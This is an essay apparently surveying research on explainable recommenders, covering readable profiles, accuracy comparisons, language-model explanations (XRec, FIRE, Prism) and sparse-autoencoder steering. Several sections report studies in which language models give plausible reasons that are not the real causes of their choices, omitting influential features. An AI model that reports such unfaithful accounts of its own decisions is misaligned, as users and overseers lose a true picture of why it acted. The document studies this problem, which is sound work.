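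Limiting the recommender to a short text also loses information. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes a system that writes profiles from reviews, so it misses any taste that reviewers seldom mention. The average rating in its data was 4 out of 5, and the vast majority of profiles contained only likes. If a profile leaves out a person's dislike of horror films, the recommender can't take it into account. The system was also notably slower than traditional recommenders.

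A profile is a complete record of what the recommender read about the person, even when it is wrong. If it contains "enjoys golf" and the person hates golf, the recommender still used that sentence, and the person can delete it. But the profile doesn't explain how the recommender got from "enjoys slow science fiction" to one film rather than another. A language model makes that choice using billions of parameters, and a system that turns the profile into an embedding again relies on numbers without fixed meanings. The program that wrote the profile is just as opaque, so the person may never find out which clicks led to the golf sentence.

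The profile is a small enough input to test thoroughly. For a profile of ten sentences, leave-one-out attribution takes only ten extra runs, and even exact Shapley values need only 1,024 runs. This testing is still necessary because editing a readable profile won't necessarily have the expected effect.

### Does accuracy suffer?

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues collected 18 papers on neural recommenders published at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They ran those seven models with their published settings and compared them with simple methods, trying 35 settings for each simple method on each dataset. Simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh, Mult-VAE, clearly beat the nearest-neighbour and graph methods but didn't consistently beat the linear method SLIM.

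The table gives some of the results, and higher is better in every row. MCRec is a neural recommender that uses paths through a graph of films and genres, and NeuMF is the neural collaborative filtering model.

| Data and measure | Neural model | Item neighbours | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings: hidden film in the top 10 | NeuMF, 71.2% | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| Pinterest: hidden item in the top 10 | NeuMF, 87.2% | 87.4% | not tested |
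| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings: share of the top 10 that was correct | MCRec, 30.8% | 33.3% | not tested |
| Netflix: share of hidden films found in the top 20 | Mult-VAE, 26.3% | 20.9% | 25.5% |

Counting neighbours, the most readable method, lost clearly in two of the four rows. SLIM, whose weights are harder to justify, closed most or all of that gap. Some of the neural models' original success came from weak comparisons. SpectralCF, for example, found 50% more of the hidden films than the best simple method on its authors' own split of the MovieLens data, but on a random split it did about as well as a list of the most popular films.

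In a longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) confirmed the pattern. Simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural models, and none of the complex models was consistently better than older learned methods. But those older methods include matrix factorisation, which is simple but not readable, so a neural network losing to a simpler method does not always support Rudin's argument.

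These studies measured whether a model could recover hidden items from fixed records, and many of the datasets contained only hundreds of thousands of interactions. Industrial tests measure how live users behave, at a much larger scale. A OneRec model learned from about 100,000 times as many examples as there are in the larger MovieLens set in the table. The 12.4% improvement from Meta's trillion-parameter network came from live tests, and Meta's ad predictions are still improving with more computing power. The survey *Explainable Recommendation* acknowledges that the progress of neural recommenders is disputed, but maintains that they work with enough data, which industry has.

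The industrial results still don't measure how much performance is lost by making a recommender readable, because Meta compared its new network with an older neural system that nobody could read either. To measure that loss, a company would have to tune a linear model on the same data and run it on the same traffic. The linear model would probably do worse, because a plain sum over past items ignores their order, and a video that nobody has watched yet has no neighbours. Scale alone may not rule it out, since Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues argue that careful sampling lets neighbourhood methods run in industrial settings.

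How much accuracy matters also depends on who loses it. Kuaishou, which values even a 0.12% gain, would have little reason to accept a readable model that lost 1%, even if viewers hardly noticed. Rudin wrote about high-stakes decisions, and choosing the next short video is seldom one of them. Delivering job and housing ads comes closer, because it can affect where people work and live. A regulator could reasonably accept a small loss of clicks there in exchange for a score that an auditor can read.

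## Do explanations written by language models describe what the recommender did?

A company can keep an unreadable ranking model and have a language model write a reason for each recommendation. Whether that reason accurately describes the ranking model's decision depends on what the language model learned to write and what information it receives about the decision. In most published systems, neither is closely related to how the ranking model made its choice.

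### Reviews as training data

To train a network to write explanations, researchers need examples of correct ones, but the usual datasets don't record why a recommender chose each item. They do contain millions of customer reviews, and *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) traces how these took the place of explanations. Early systems filled in fixed templates with an item's attributes, which kept the text close to the model's logic but made it stiff. Later systems generated text without templates. Att2Seq and NRT used recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, PETER used a transformer, and PEPLER adapted a language model already trained on general text.

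These systems learn to predict the words of a customer's review from information about the customer and the item. Their training objective doesn't include how a recommender scored the item, so the network learns what a customer might write after a purchase. Sani and colleagues report that, for one hotel, PETER produced "i would recommend this hotel for a short stay", which gives no reason. Only 8% of PETER's hotel sentences were distinct, and several systems repeatedly produced versions of "the pool is nice".

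The usual measures of quality also give higher scores to explanations that resemble real reviews. BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with the real review, while BERTScore compares the words' embeddings. Sani and colleagues scrambled a sentence praising a hotel into "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I", and it still got a BERTScore of 0.94 out of 1.

### Reasons to like an item and reasons for choosing it

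Said (2024) reviewed the early research in *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* and concluded that language models tend to write justifications, which give reasons someone might like an item, rather than explanations of why the system chose it. Of the 232 papers his search found, only six used a language model to explain recommendations.

*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) uses *The Bourne Identity* to illustrate the difference between an explanation that is true of the film and one that is faithful to the recommender. A recommender that uses only people's viewing records might suggest the film to a James Bond fan. The explanation "because it is an action film about a spy" is true of the film, but the recommender had no information about the plot. The faithful explanation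 is that people who liked the Bond films also liked this one. Fact-checking the first explanation wouldn't catch the error, because what it says about the film is correct.

Justifications can still help someone decide what to watch. They mislead when a platform presents them as the reason for its choice, and good writing makes this harder to notice. Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026), in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, included a recommender that ranked items only by popularity. A language model rated explanations of its recommendations from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Templates that correctly gave popularity as the reason averaged 1.93 for music and 2.34 for films. Explanations written by a language model that was also given the user's profile and recent activity averaged 4.03 to 4.18, not far below the 4.15 to 4.51 for two personalised recommenders.

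The transparency ratings are the most troubling. For music, the honest template scored 1.01, almost the lowest possible, while texts that linked popular songs to the user's tastes scored 3.40 to 3.71. The rater saw the user's profile but not the recommender, so it could judge only plausibility. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) describes a study that puts people in the same position. Some of the study's explanations come from prompts that prevent the writing model from including anything true about the user's tastes or the recommender.

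### XRec

In *XRec*, Ma, Ren and Huang (2024) tried to tie a language model's explanations more closely to the recommender by giving the model embeddings from LightGCN, a recommender that works on a graph of users and items. Each layer of LightGCN replaces the embedding of a user or item with a weighted sum of its neighbours' embeddings. The final embedding is the average over all layers, and the score is again a dot product.

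A language model can't use these embeddings directly, because its own word embeddings have a different length and were trained separately. XRec therefore passes them through an adapter, made up of eight small linear transformations and a gate that sets how much each one contributes. The language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, stays frozen, so training changes only the adapter.

XRec prompts the language model to explain, in at most 50 words, why the user would interact with the item. The prompt includes the item's name, written profiles of the user and the item, and two positions reserved for the adapted embeddings. Two positions in a long prompt could easily have little influence, so XRec adds the embeddings again at every layer of the language model.

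GPT-3.5 generates the target texts for training from customers' reviews, each explaining why the customer would enjoy the item. In one example, a restaurant review praises the food and drinks but mentions that service was slow at first. The target text lists delicious food, great drinks and a "cozy atmosphere", which the review never mentions, and leaves out the slow service. Training adjusts the adapter in whatever way makes such texts more probable.

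If LightGCN also made the recommendation, XRec's language model receives the two embeddings that determined the score. It doesn't receive the score, the item's rank, the competing items or the past actions that mattered most, and training doesn't reward it for inferring them. XRec is also meant to work with any recommender. If a different one made the recommendation, the language model receives the chosen item but no information about how that recommender chose it.

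In *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"*, Mishra, Bibo and colleagues (2025) retrained the adapter and confirmed two of the original claims, that XRec writes a different text for each pair of user and item and that adding the embeddings at every layer helps. They did not find that XRec consistently beats older systems or that the written profiles always improve it.

They also tested what the embeddings contribute, using Amazon book data. Another language model scored how similar the generated texts were to the target texts. The score fell from 67.1 to 57.8 without the embeddings, and to 57.3 when every example used the same two random embeddings. The real embeddings therefore carry information that helps predict the target text, but some of their effect is on style. Texts generated with them typically began with a phrase such as "The user would enjoy", while those generated without them had a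 more conversational tone.

Uniqueness is also a weak sign of quality, because all 300 texts in the test with random embeddings were still unique, although the embeddings contained nothing about the user or the item. Mishra and colleagues consider XRec's independence from the recommender its biggest limitation, especially for unusual recommendations, when users most need an explanation.

### Comparing the text with the review

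*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, December 2025) tested whether the explanations these systems write at least agree with the reviews they learned from. A language model split each review into short statements about single aspects of the product and marked each as positive, negative or neutral. From a sweater review, for example, it extracted that the design is cute, the material feels cheap and the size is accurate, and it discarded the remark that the sweater was a gift for a sister. A fixed rule then joined the statements into a reference text. The data covered more than 1.1 million reviews in five Amazon categories.

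Kabongo and Guigue trained six systems, including CER, a version of PETER that matches the text to the predicted rating. Another language model judged the text they generated. Precision is the share of statements in the text that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's statements that the text covers. If a system wrote that the sweater has a cute design and soft wool, its precision would be 1/2 and its recall 1/3. The table gives each system's lowest and highest averages across the five categories.

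| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| NRT | 4.4% to 21.0% | 0.3% to 10.4% |
| Att2Seq | 23.3% to 28.2% | 18.9% to 23.9% |
| PETER | 18.5% to 24.4% | 12.0% to 15.0% |
| CER | 19.1% to 26.0% | 11.8% to 16.8% |
| PEPLER | 15.7% to 25.6% | 12.5% to 20.8% |
| XRec | 23.0% to 32.9% | 19.1% to 29.9% |

Precision ranged from 4.38%, for NRT on toys, to 32.88%, for XRec on sports goods. The same systems scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore F1, which combines word-level precision and recall. They appeared to do well by that measure, although the references didn't support most of their statements.

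The ranking of the systems is less certain than the low scores. Kabongo and Guigue also used a second judge, a smaller model that checks whether one statement implies or contradicts another. XRec had the highest precision in four of the five categories with the first judge, but the lowest in four of the five with the second. In four categories, the second judge also scored XRec's statements as contradicting the reference more strongly than they agreed with it.

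Kabongo and Guigue call the unsupported statements hallucinations, which is too strong, because the sweater may really be made of soft wool even if this customer didn't mention it. The systems are also predicting a review written after a recommender would have made its choice. Their low precision shows that they are bad at the task they were trained for, not whether they are faithful to a recommender. Suppose a recommender suggested the sweater because people who bought the same boots had also bought it. A text giving that reason would be faithful but have a precision of zero, while "You will like the cute design" would be unfaithful but have perfect precision.

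### FIRE

Sani and colleagues' own system, also called FIRE, bases its explanations on the inputs that most influenced the prediction. A language model first extracts customers' needs and items' features from past reviews, and a program groups similar phrases. For each group, FIRE records how often it appears in a user's or item's reviews and the sum of the ratings in those reviews. XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, uses these quantities to predict whether the user's rating will be positive, neutral or negative. SHAP then assigns each input a share of the prediction, and a language model writes a sentence from the names of the most influential inputs and the predicted rating.

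FIRE lost little accuracy by using named inputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its predictions scored 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, compared with 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63 for the best of the older systems.

Unlike XRec's text, FIRE's text starts from a calculation about the model that made the prediction, but the language model that writes the text can still distort the result. In the published algorithm, the prompt names the inputs with the largest SHAP values but doesn't include whether each one counted for or against the prediction. Suppose FIRE predicts a negative rating for a hotel although its cleanliness counted in its favour. The language model receives "cleanliness" and "negative", and may well write that the hotel is dirty.

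The language model is also prompted to link a need to a feature, even if XGBoost never combined them. In one failure that Sani and colleagues report, the explanation presents an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms as meeting a guest's wish for convenient dining.

The tests of FIRE would not detect either problem. Sani and colleagues extracted the need and the feature from each real review and checked whether the generated text contained the same ones. FIRE matched the need in 50% to 57% of cases and the feature in 24% to 50%. It did better than the older systems on hotels and films, but on restaurants PRAG, which retrieves past reviews, equalled it on needs and beat it on features, by 29% to 26%. This test again compares explanations with reviews, a standard that Sani and colleagues themselves reject. They also checked whether the text's tone fits the predicted rating, but the prompt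 already contains that rating, so a language model could pass this test while ignoring the SHAP values. A better test would give the language model a different list of inputs with the same predicted rating and check whether the text changed accordingly.

### Prism

*The Oracle and The Prism* (Jiaheng Zhang, 2025) takes the opposite approach and separates explanation from ranking completely. Any recommender can choose the item. A second model, Prism, then receives the item and the user's history and writes an explanation. Prism has 140 million parameters and learned to imitate explanations that an 11-billion-parameter language model wrote for many such pairs.

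Thirty graduate students rated the explanations from 1 to 5. On MovieLens, Prism scored 4.12 for faithfulness and its much larger teacher model scored 2.92. On Yelp, the scores were 4.06 and 2.87. Prism took 0.19 seconds per explanation, while the teacher took 4.6. The teacher sometimes invented facts, such as that *Back to the Future* was based on *The Wizard of Oz*, and Prism often left such claims out. The paper suggests that a small model learns the common patterns in its training data but not the occasional errors.

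However, the Prism paper defines faithfulness as factual grounding in the user's history. By that definition, an explanation is unfaithful if it says someone likes westerns when they have never watched one, but it can be faithful even if it gives a reason the recommender never used. Prism couldn't have known the real reason anyway, because it receives only the chosen item from the recommender. If two recommenders picked the same film for different reasons, Prism would receive the same information from both.

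The test of whether Prism works with different recommenders used no real recommenders. For one user, Prism received a film the person had watched, a popular film and a random film. It linked the first to the user's taste for satire, though no recommender had chosen it. It described the random film, *Seven Samurai*, as a comedy about sex and relationships. The paper treats this error as useful because it exposes a poor recommendation, but a user would read a false description of the film.

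*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) tests whether explanations from its own system, RecPIE, are faithful. The test checks whether the explanations mention the places known in advance to drive a recommendation, but it covers only four cases. The paper also compares RecPIE's explanations with reasons that consumers gave for their own preferences, which is closer to a test of plausibility.

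### When the language model makes the choice

One way to try to close the gap is to have the same language model choose the item and explain it, but this doesn't guarantee that the reasons it gives are the real ones. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) criticises explanations written after the fact as rationalisations, and instead uses written guidelines both to recommend items and to explain the recommendations. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model generates an explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which models' written reasoning often left out hints that had influenced their answers.

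In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested this on recommendations. The test used 100 invented clients, each with 18 features, such as age, goals and assets. Eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each matched every client with one of 13 financial advisors, then listed the three features that they said had influenced the choice most.

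To measure a feature's necessity, the researchers changed it to the most different value available, ran the model three times and counted how often it chose another advisor. If changing a client's age led to a different advisor in two of the three runs, age had a necessity of 0.67. To measure its sufficiency, they kept that feature, replaced the other 17 with "unknown" and counted how often the model still chose the original advisor.

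The order in which the models listed their three features correlated only 0.35 on average with either measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In about 58% of responses, at least one unlisted feature scored higher than the weakest listed one. That figure probably overstates the problem, because with 15 unlisted features and three runs each, one of them can score high by chance. In a second task, rating risky prompts, only three or four features were present at a time, and the rate fell to 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency.

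The models' reasons were much more accurate on average than in individual cases. Across all clients, how often the models listed a feature had a correlation of 0.90 with its average necessity. The lists therefore show fairly well what usually matters to these models, but they are a poor guide to why one client got a particular advisor, which is what the client would want to know. GPT-5.4 left out a feature with higher sufficiency in 76% of responses without reasoning and 40% at the highest reasoning setting, but more reasoning didn't steadily improve the order of the features it listed.

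*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives more favourable evidence from outside recommendation. When other models had a language model's explanations, their accuracy in predicting its behaviour rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These results are compatible with those of Pawar and colleagues, since an explanation can contain useful information and still omit an important cause.

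### Reasoning written before the choice

Some generative recommenders write out their reasoning before they produce an item's code, so the text can at least affect the choice. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) evaluates such reasoning on five points, including whether it describes the user's history accurately and agrees with the intended item. None of them tests whether changing the reasoning changes the recommendation. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) warns that readable reasoning isn't necessarily useful, and tests whether the interests named in the reasoning are enough to retrieve the right item.

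In *Rethinking Latent Reasoning for Generative Recommendation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning that a larger language model had written in three steps: an analysis of the customer's past purchases, a description of their preferences, and a guess at what they intended to buy. They removed one step at a time and measured the probability the recommender then assigned to the item the customer chose next. On Amazon beauty products, including the purchase analysis raised the average log-probability of each part of the item's code by 0.018, making each part about 2% more probable. Including the preferences lowered it by 0.063 (about 6% less probable), and including the intention lowered it by 0.031 (about 3% less probable).

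The two steps that sound most like reasons therefore made the correct item less probable. In a separate experiment on musical instruments, training on the purchase analysis alone cut the reasoning text by more than 61% and improved all six measures of accuracy. These results show whether the reasoning helps predict the customer's choice, but not whether it explains the model's recommendation. One could test that by changing "prefers fragrance-free products" to "prefers strong perfumes" in the reasoning and checking whether the recommended item changes to match.

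Evidence is mixed on whether written reasoning makes recommendations more accurate. *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) tried several kinds of written reasoning as training data, and all of them did worse than training the model only to predict the next item. *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (2026) found that a model trained with written reasons put the right item first more often when it also wrote a reason before choosing. In an eight-week live test, customers clicked on its recommendations 1.61 times as often as on those of an older machine-learning system. Only the new system's recommendations came with reasons, so the test can't show how much of the increase came from better recommendations and how much from persuasive text.

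## What can be learned by looking inside a trained recommender?

Prism can write a fluent reason for a recommendation without receiving any of the numbers the recommender computed. An engineer or auditor with a saved copy of the model can read all of those numbers, but finding out what they stand for is hard. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, borrowed from research on language models. It is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a few active units chosen from many, in the hope that each unit has one meaning.

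### Why one number has several meanings

Training determines a recommender's scores but not the coordinates of its embeddings, so a single number in an embedding need not mean anything. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) describes another reason individual numbers are hard to interpret, called superposition, in which each internal number helps to record several unrelated concepts at once.

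Suppose a recommender stores only two numbers per person but has three interests to record: golf, cooking and horror films. It can give each interest its own direction in the plane, with golf at (1, 0), cooking at (−0.5, 0.87) and horror at (−0.5, −0.87). Neither number then stands for a single interest, since the first is positive for golf and negative for the other two. A person with one interest is still easy to identify, but the directions for someone who loves all three add up to (0, 0), the same as for someone who likes none. The arrangement therefore works only if most people have few of the interests at once.

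In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) looked for film genres in the internal numbers of GPTRec, a small transformer that predicts the next film from the earlier ones. For each of 19 genres, they picked whichever of the 64 numbers correlated most strongly with it. The average correlation was only 0.20.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

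The autoencoder takes an embedding x and rewrites it as a longer list of units, a. It then tries to rebuild the embedding from those units. In the version that Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, use, the steps are:

z = W_encᵀ(x − b)

a = TopK(z)

x̂ = W_dec a + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b and takes the dot product of the result with one column of the matrix W_enc for each unit. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving value by that unit's direction, which is a column of W_dec, then adds the results together and restores the offset. Training leaves the recommender alone and adjusts only W_enc, W_dec and b, to minimise:

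‖x − x̂‖² + γ × L_aux

The first term is the squared difference between the embedding and its reconstruction. Dead units never reach the top K, so they stop learning. L_aux, with weight γ, trains them to reconstruct the error that the active units leave.

Suppose a user's embedding is (−1, 1.6) and training has found the three directions from the example, with no offset and K set to 1. The dot products are −1 for the golf direction, 1.89 for cooking and −0.89 for horror. TopK keeps only the 1.89, and the decoder returns 1.89 × (−0.5, 0.87), or about (−0.95, 1.64), which is close to the original. The calculation doesn't label the unit, so a researcher runs many videos or viewing histories through the encoder and looks at which ones activate it most. If nearly all of them involve cooking, the researcher labels the unit "cooking", and the user's embedding can then be described as "cooking, 1.89".

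Real autoencoders have many more units. Ahmadov and Mansoury expand a user's 64 numbers into between 2,048 and 8,192 units and keep between 36 and 56 of them active. Klenitskiy and colleagues instead penalize the sum of all activations, which pushes most of them to zero without fixing how many units stay active.

Adding more units can also make the labels less accurate. A broad "horror" unit may stop responding to vampire films once another unit specialises in them, so its label no longer quite fits. Alfasi and colleagues limit this with a nested design named after Matryoshka dolls. The first five units have to reconstruct the embedding on their own, then the first ten, and so on up to 50. This keeps the early units broad.

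### Does a unit follow a known category?

A unit's label, such as "cooking", is a guess until someone checks it. Researchers can compare the unit's activity with known categories, run the recommender on the reconstructed numbers, or change the unit and see how the recommendations change. The table lists the recommenders they have tried this on in studies from July 2025 to July 2026.

| Recommender | Data | Numbers per embedding | Units | Source of the labels |
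|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTRec and BERT4Rec, transformers | MovieLens, Music4All | 64 | 2,048 | Correlation with genres |
| SASRec, a transformer | MovieLens, BeerAdvocate, Yelp | 64 | 2,048 to 8,192 | Response to invented users |
| Matrix factorisation and neural collaborative filtering | MovieLens, Last.fm | 20 for films, 100 for music | 22 for films, 70 for music | GPT-4.5, from the top items |
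| ELSA and MultVAE, autoencoders | MovieLens | 1,024 | 8,192 | Tags written by users |
| Matrix factorisation | Amazon Fashion | 20 | 50 | Claude Opus 4.5, from the top items |

In GPTRec, the sparse autoencoder raised the average correlation between a genre and its best match from 0.20 to 0.44. Horror reached 0.71 and science fiction 0.64, but crime only 0.29. The gain doesn't seem to come from having 2,048 units to choose from instead of 64 numbers, because the average hardly changed between autoencoders of different sizes once they had more than 256 units. In BERT4Rec, which learns to fill gaps in a viewing history, the average rose from 0.14 to 0.29. The results were worst for broad categories. For pop music, one of GPTRec's original numbers matched better than any unit.

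Some units matched patterns that no genre list contained. One was active on Japanese animation but hardly on other animated films, another on the *Star Wars* series, and another on films from the 1980s. Klenitskiy and colleagues had trained GPTRec only on sequences of film IDs, without titles, languages or dates, so the model must have learned these patterns from which films the same people watched.

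When a language model labels units, it usually sees only the items that activate each unit most, and these are the easiest to name. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) counted how many of a unit's top items carried the matching tag. In matrix factorisation, all of the top 50 films for the comedy, horror and science fiction units carried it. The country music unit matched on all of its top 10 artists but on only 56% of its top 50. In neural collaborative filtering, 65% of the top 50 films for the "drama" unit were dramas, but this is less impressive given that dramas make up 47% of all viewing records in the larger MovieLens data that Klenitskiy and colleagues used.

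A label can also fit a unit's items but misidentify what they have in common. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) reports one unit that was the best match for the tags "Anthony Hopkins", "Ralph Fiennes", "Edward Norton" and "FBI". Any of these would have been a plausible label, but the films share the character Hannibal Lecter, and that tag described the unit best.

Alfasi and colleagues scored each unit by how similar the products that activated it most strongly were to one another in the recommender's embeddings. A unit that Claude had labelled as women's clothing had one of the lowest scores of all 50. They conclude that a unit can have a readable label without being coherent. But women's products make up 53% of this recommender's ordinary output, so a unit with no clear meaning could get such a label.

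The most generous labels are in *SAERec* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where a language model named each unit from ten associated words. It labelled one list "Hair care and styling" because of words like "hairdresser", "haircolor" and "clipper", though the list also included "badger", "mechanical", "matrix" and "extent" and the prompt allowed the answer "Cannot Tell". SAERec differs from the other systems because its autoencoder takes a language model's embeddings of customer reviews as input and passes the resulting units to a new recommender. The units therefore describe what customers wrote, and can't show what an existing recommender had learned.

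Ahmadov and Mansoury avoid naming units after their top items. They wanted to find units that respond to popularity, so they invented users who had watched only the most popular tenth of items and others who had watched only the least popular tenth. For each unit they computed Cohen's d, the gap between its average activations for the two groups, divided by their typical spread:

d = (mean for popular − mean for unpopular) / √((σ²_popular + σ²_unpopular) / 2)

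If a unit averages 3 for the first group and 1 for the second, and both have a standard deviation of 2, d is 1. This method tests every unit against one stated question, so it leaves less room to choose a label that makes a unit look more meaningful than it is. The result also held for real users. The ten who most strongly activated the unit with the highest d had more popular items in their histories than the typical user.

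### Do the recommendations survive reconstruction?

A unit may match a genre perfectly even when the reconstruction as a whole is a poor copy of the embedding. To find out how good the copy is, researchers replace the embedding x with its reconstruction x̂ and run the rest of the recommender. They usually measure the result by nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items a person chose appear near the top of the list.

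Spišák and colleagues used an autoencoder to reconstruct 1,024-number embeddings from the recommender ELSA. The reconstructions kept 87% of the original nDCG with 8 active units per user, and 94% with 32. Training the autoencoder to match the angle of each embedding instead of its exact position raised the 94% to 97%. Their other recommender, MultVAE, was much harder to reconstruct, and the same change made its results significantly worse. Spišák and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that the method suits any recommender.

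In Ahmadov and Mansoury's tests, nDCG barely fell on MovieLens, from 0.1204 to 0.1202, and fell a little more on Yelp, from 0.0202 to 0.0197. The setting that Klenitskiy and colleagues chose for GPTRec lowered nDCG only from 0.100 to 0.098, but it leaves an average of 102 units active to describe an embedding of 64 numbers. Each unit may be easier to name, but the full description of one moment in a user's history is longer. When the penalty allowed only about nine active units, nDCG fell to 0.087.

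The percentage of accuracy that a reconstruction keeps should also be compared with a baseline above zero. At the harshest penalty, Klenitskiy and colleagues' reconstruction captured only 0.01% of the variation in GPTRec's numbers, yet nDCG was still 0.039. A recommender can apparently get more than a third of its usual score with almost no information from that layer, perhaps by recommending films that most people watch. An autoencoder that keeps 87% of the score has therefore lost more than 13% of what is personal to the user.

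Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal recommendations either, since two different lists can contain the same number of good guesses. Arviv and colleagues compared the lists themselves. They found that an autoencoder trained only to copy embeddings preserved the top 30 poorly, because a small error in an embedding can reverse two close scores. Their solution was to add the error in the recommender's predictions to the training objective:

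L = α‖e − ẽ‖² + β × average of (ŷ − ỹ)² + sparsity penalty

Here e is a user's or item's embedding, ẽ is its reconstruction, and ŷ and ỹ are the scores the recommender computes from e and ẽ. Raising β made the lists more faithful to what the recommender does, but past a certain point the units became less sparse and harder to interpret.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the labels are correct. If someone shuffled them, so that the horror unit was called "golf", every number in this test would stay the same.

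### What happens when someone changes a unit?

Steering, which means changing a unit and decoding the result, tests the label directly. In the earlier example, setting the golf unit to 2 adds 2 × (1, 0) to the user's reconstruction, moving it from (−0.95, 1.64) to (1.05, 1.64). The score of a golf video with the embedding (1, 0) then rises from −0.95 to 1.05. The score of a cooking video at (−0.5, 0.87) drops from 1.90 to 0.90, and the video loses first place. A reader would expect the first change from the label "golf", but not the second, which happens because the cooking video's embedding points partly away from the golf direction.

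To steer recommendations towards a chosen unit, Spišák and colleagues scale a user's active units so that they sum to 1, multiply them all by 1 − α, and add α to the chosen unit. For one user, who had watched 33 films, the recommendations before steering leaned towards classic Hollywood, musicals and film noir. With α at 0.15, the "David Lynch" unit added *Mulholland Drive* and the "children" unit added *Toy Story*. The "love story" unit added *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suit the user's existing tastes.

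Klenitskiy and colleagues turned up the GPTRec units that matched five genres, and each genre's share of the recommendations rose steadily. For most units, accuracy and variety fell by less than 10% as long as the activation stayed between −2 and 2. In BERT4Rec, however, turning up the unit that best matched westerns mostly produced war films. That unit's correlation with westerns was only 0.16, the lowest of any genre's best match, but the low correlation didn't show that the unit would promote war films. Steering is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence because it can prove a label wrong and, unlike a correlation, can reveal whether the later parts of the model use a unit at all.

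A steering experiment also needs a control, since any disturbance will change some recommendations. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) compared their adjustments with random noise. They wanted SASRec to recommend films more evenly, as measured by the Gini index, where 0 means equal exposure. When they adjusted 1,024 of the 4,096 units on MovieLens, the index fell from 0.749 to 0.747. Noise in the same number of units lowered it slightly more, to 0.739, but also reduced accuracy more. Their adjustments clearly outperformed noise only when they changed at least three quarters of the units, each in proportion to its link with popularity. With 3,072 units the index fell to 0.702, compared with 0.737 for noise, and with all 4,096 it fell to 0.668, compared with 0.739 for noise. Popularity seems to be spread over much of this model rather than stored in a few units.

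The 2026 paper adds a better control, in which randomly chosen units receive the same adjustments. On MovieLens, targeted steering raised the share of films that appeared in at least five people's recommendations to 57%, compared with 48% for random units and 47% for noise. For beers, the figures were 29%, 24% and 21%. On Yelp, the gap was only two percentage points, and random units did slightly better when the threshold for choosing units was stricter.

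Other steering effects have been small. Alfasi and colleagues multiplied six "women's fashion" units by 1.5 for 50 users, and the share of women's products in the top 50 rose from 53% to 54%. Halving the units lowered it to 52%. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but each was about half a product per list, and it's hard to rule out chance without a comparison to randomly chosen units. In SAERec, giving more weight to skin-care units raised the number of skin-care products recommended by 2.8%, from 6,819 to 7,011.

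Large effects often require setting units to values the model never produces. Activations in GPTRec's autoencoder can't be negative, and few reach 5. For one science fiction fan, turning the science fiction unit off by setting it to 0 removed only some of the science fiction films from the list. The rest disappeared at −2. Other units must also have contributed to recommending those films, so "because the science fiction unit was active" would have been an incomplete reason for recommending them. Steering shows what a unit can do, but to learn what it did for one recommendation, a researcher would have to change it from its ordinary value to 0 and check whether that item drops, much like deleting a film from the history. Neither test explains how the model computed the unit's value from the person's clicks.

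Control over a unit can also serve purposes other than explanation. Arviv and colleagues raised the value of one unit in Bob Dylan's embedding, and Dylan began to appear in the top 30 for people who mainly listen to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. A platform could do this for a paying record label and truthfully report which unit produced the match, but it would still have misled the listener about the music.

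### Simpler methods and repeated runs

Someone who already knows which concept they want can often find it without an autoencoder. A linear probe is a formula that a researcher trains on labelled examples to detect one concept in a model's internal numbers. Klenitskiy and colleagues trained one for each genre in GPTRec. The average correlation was 0.7, compared with 0.44 for the autoencoder, as expected since the probes learned from the genre labels. The probes also steered the model about as well as the autoencoder for science fiction, action and fantasy, better for children's films, and worse for westerns, which are rare in the data.

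Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a more negative conclusion about language models a few months earlier. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), the team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal numbers. Probes on the original numbers beat probes on sparse units, especially for kinds of request missing from the training data, and the team shifted its effort away from sparse autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues replied the same year with a paper whose title summarizes its argument, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The recommender studies mostly support them. A platform that wants to recommend more or less horror can train a probe, but few people would have thought to train one for films released around 2004 and 2005, which another of GPTRec's units responds to.

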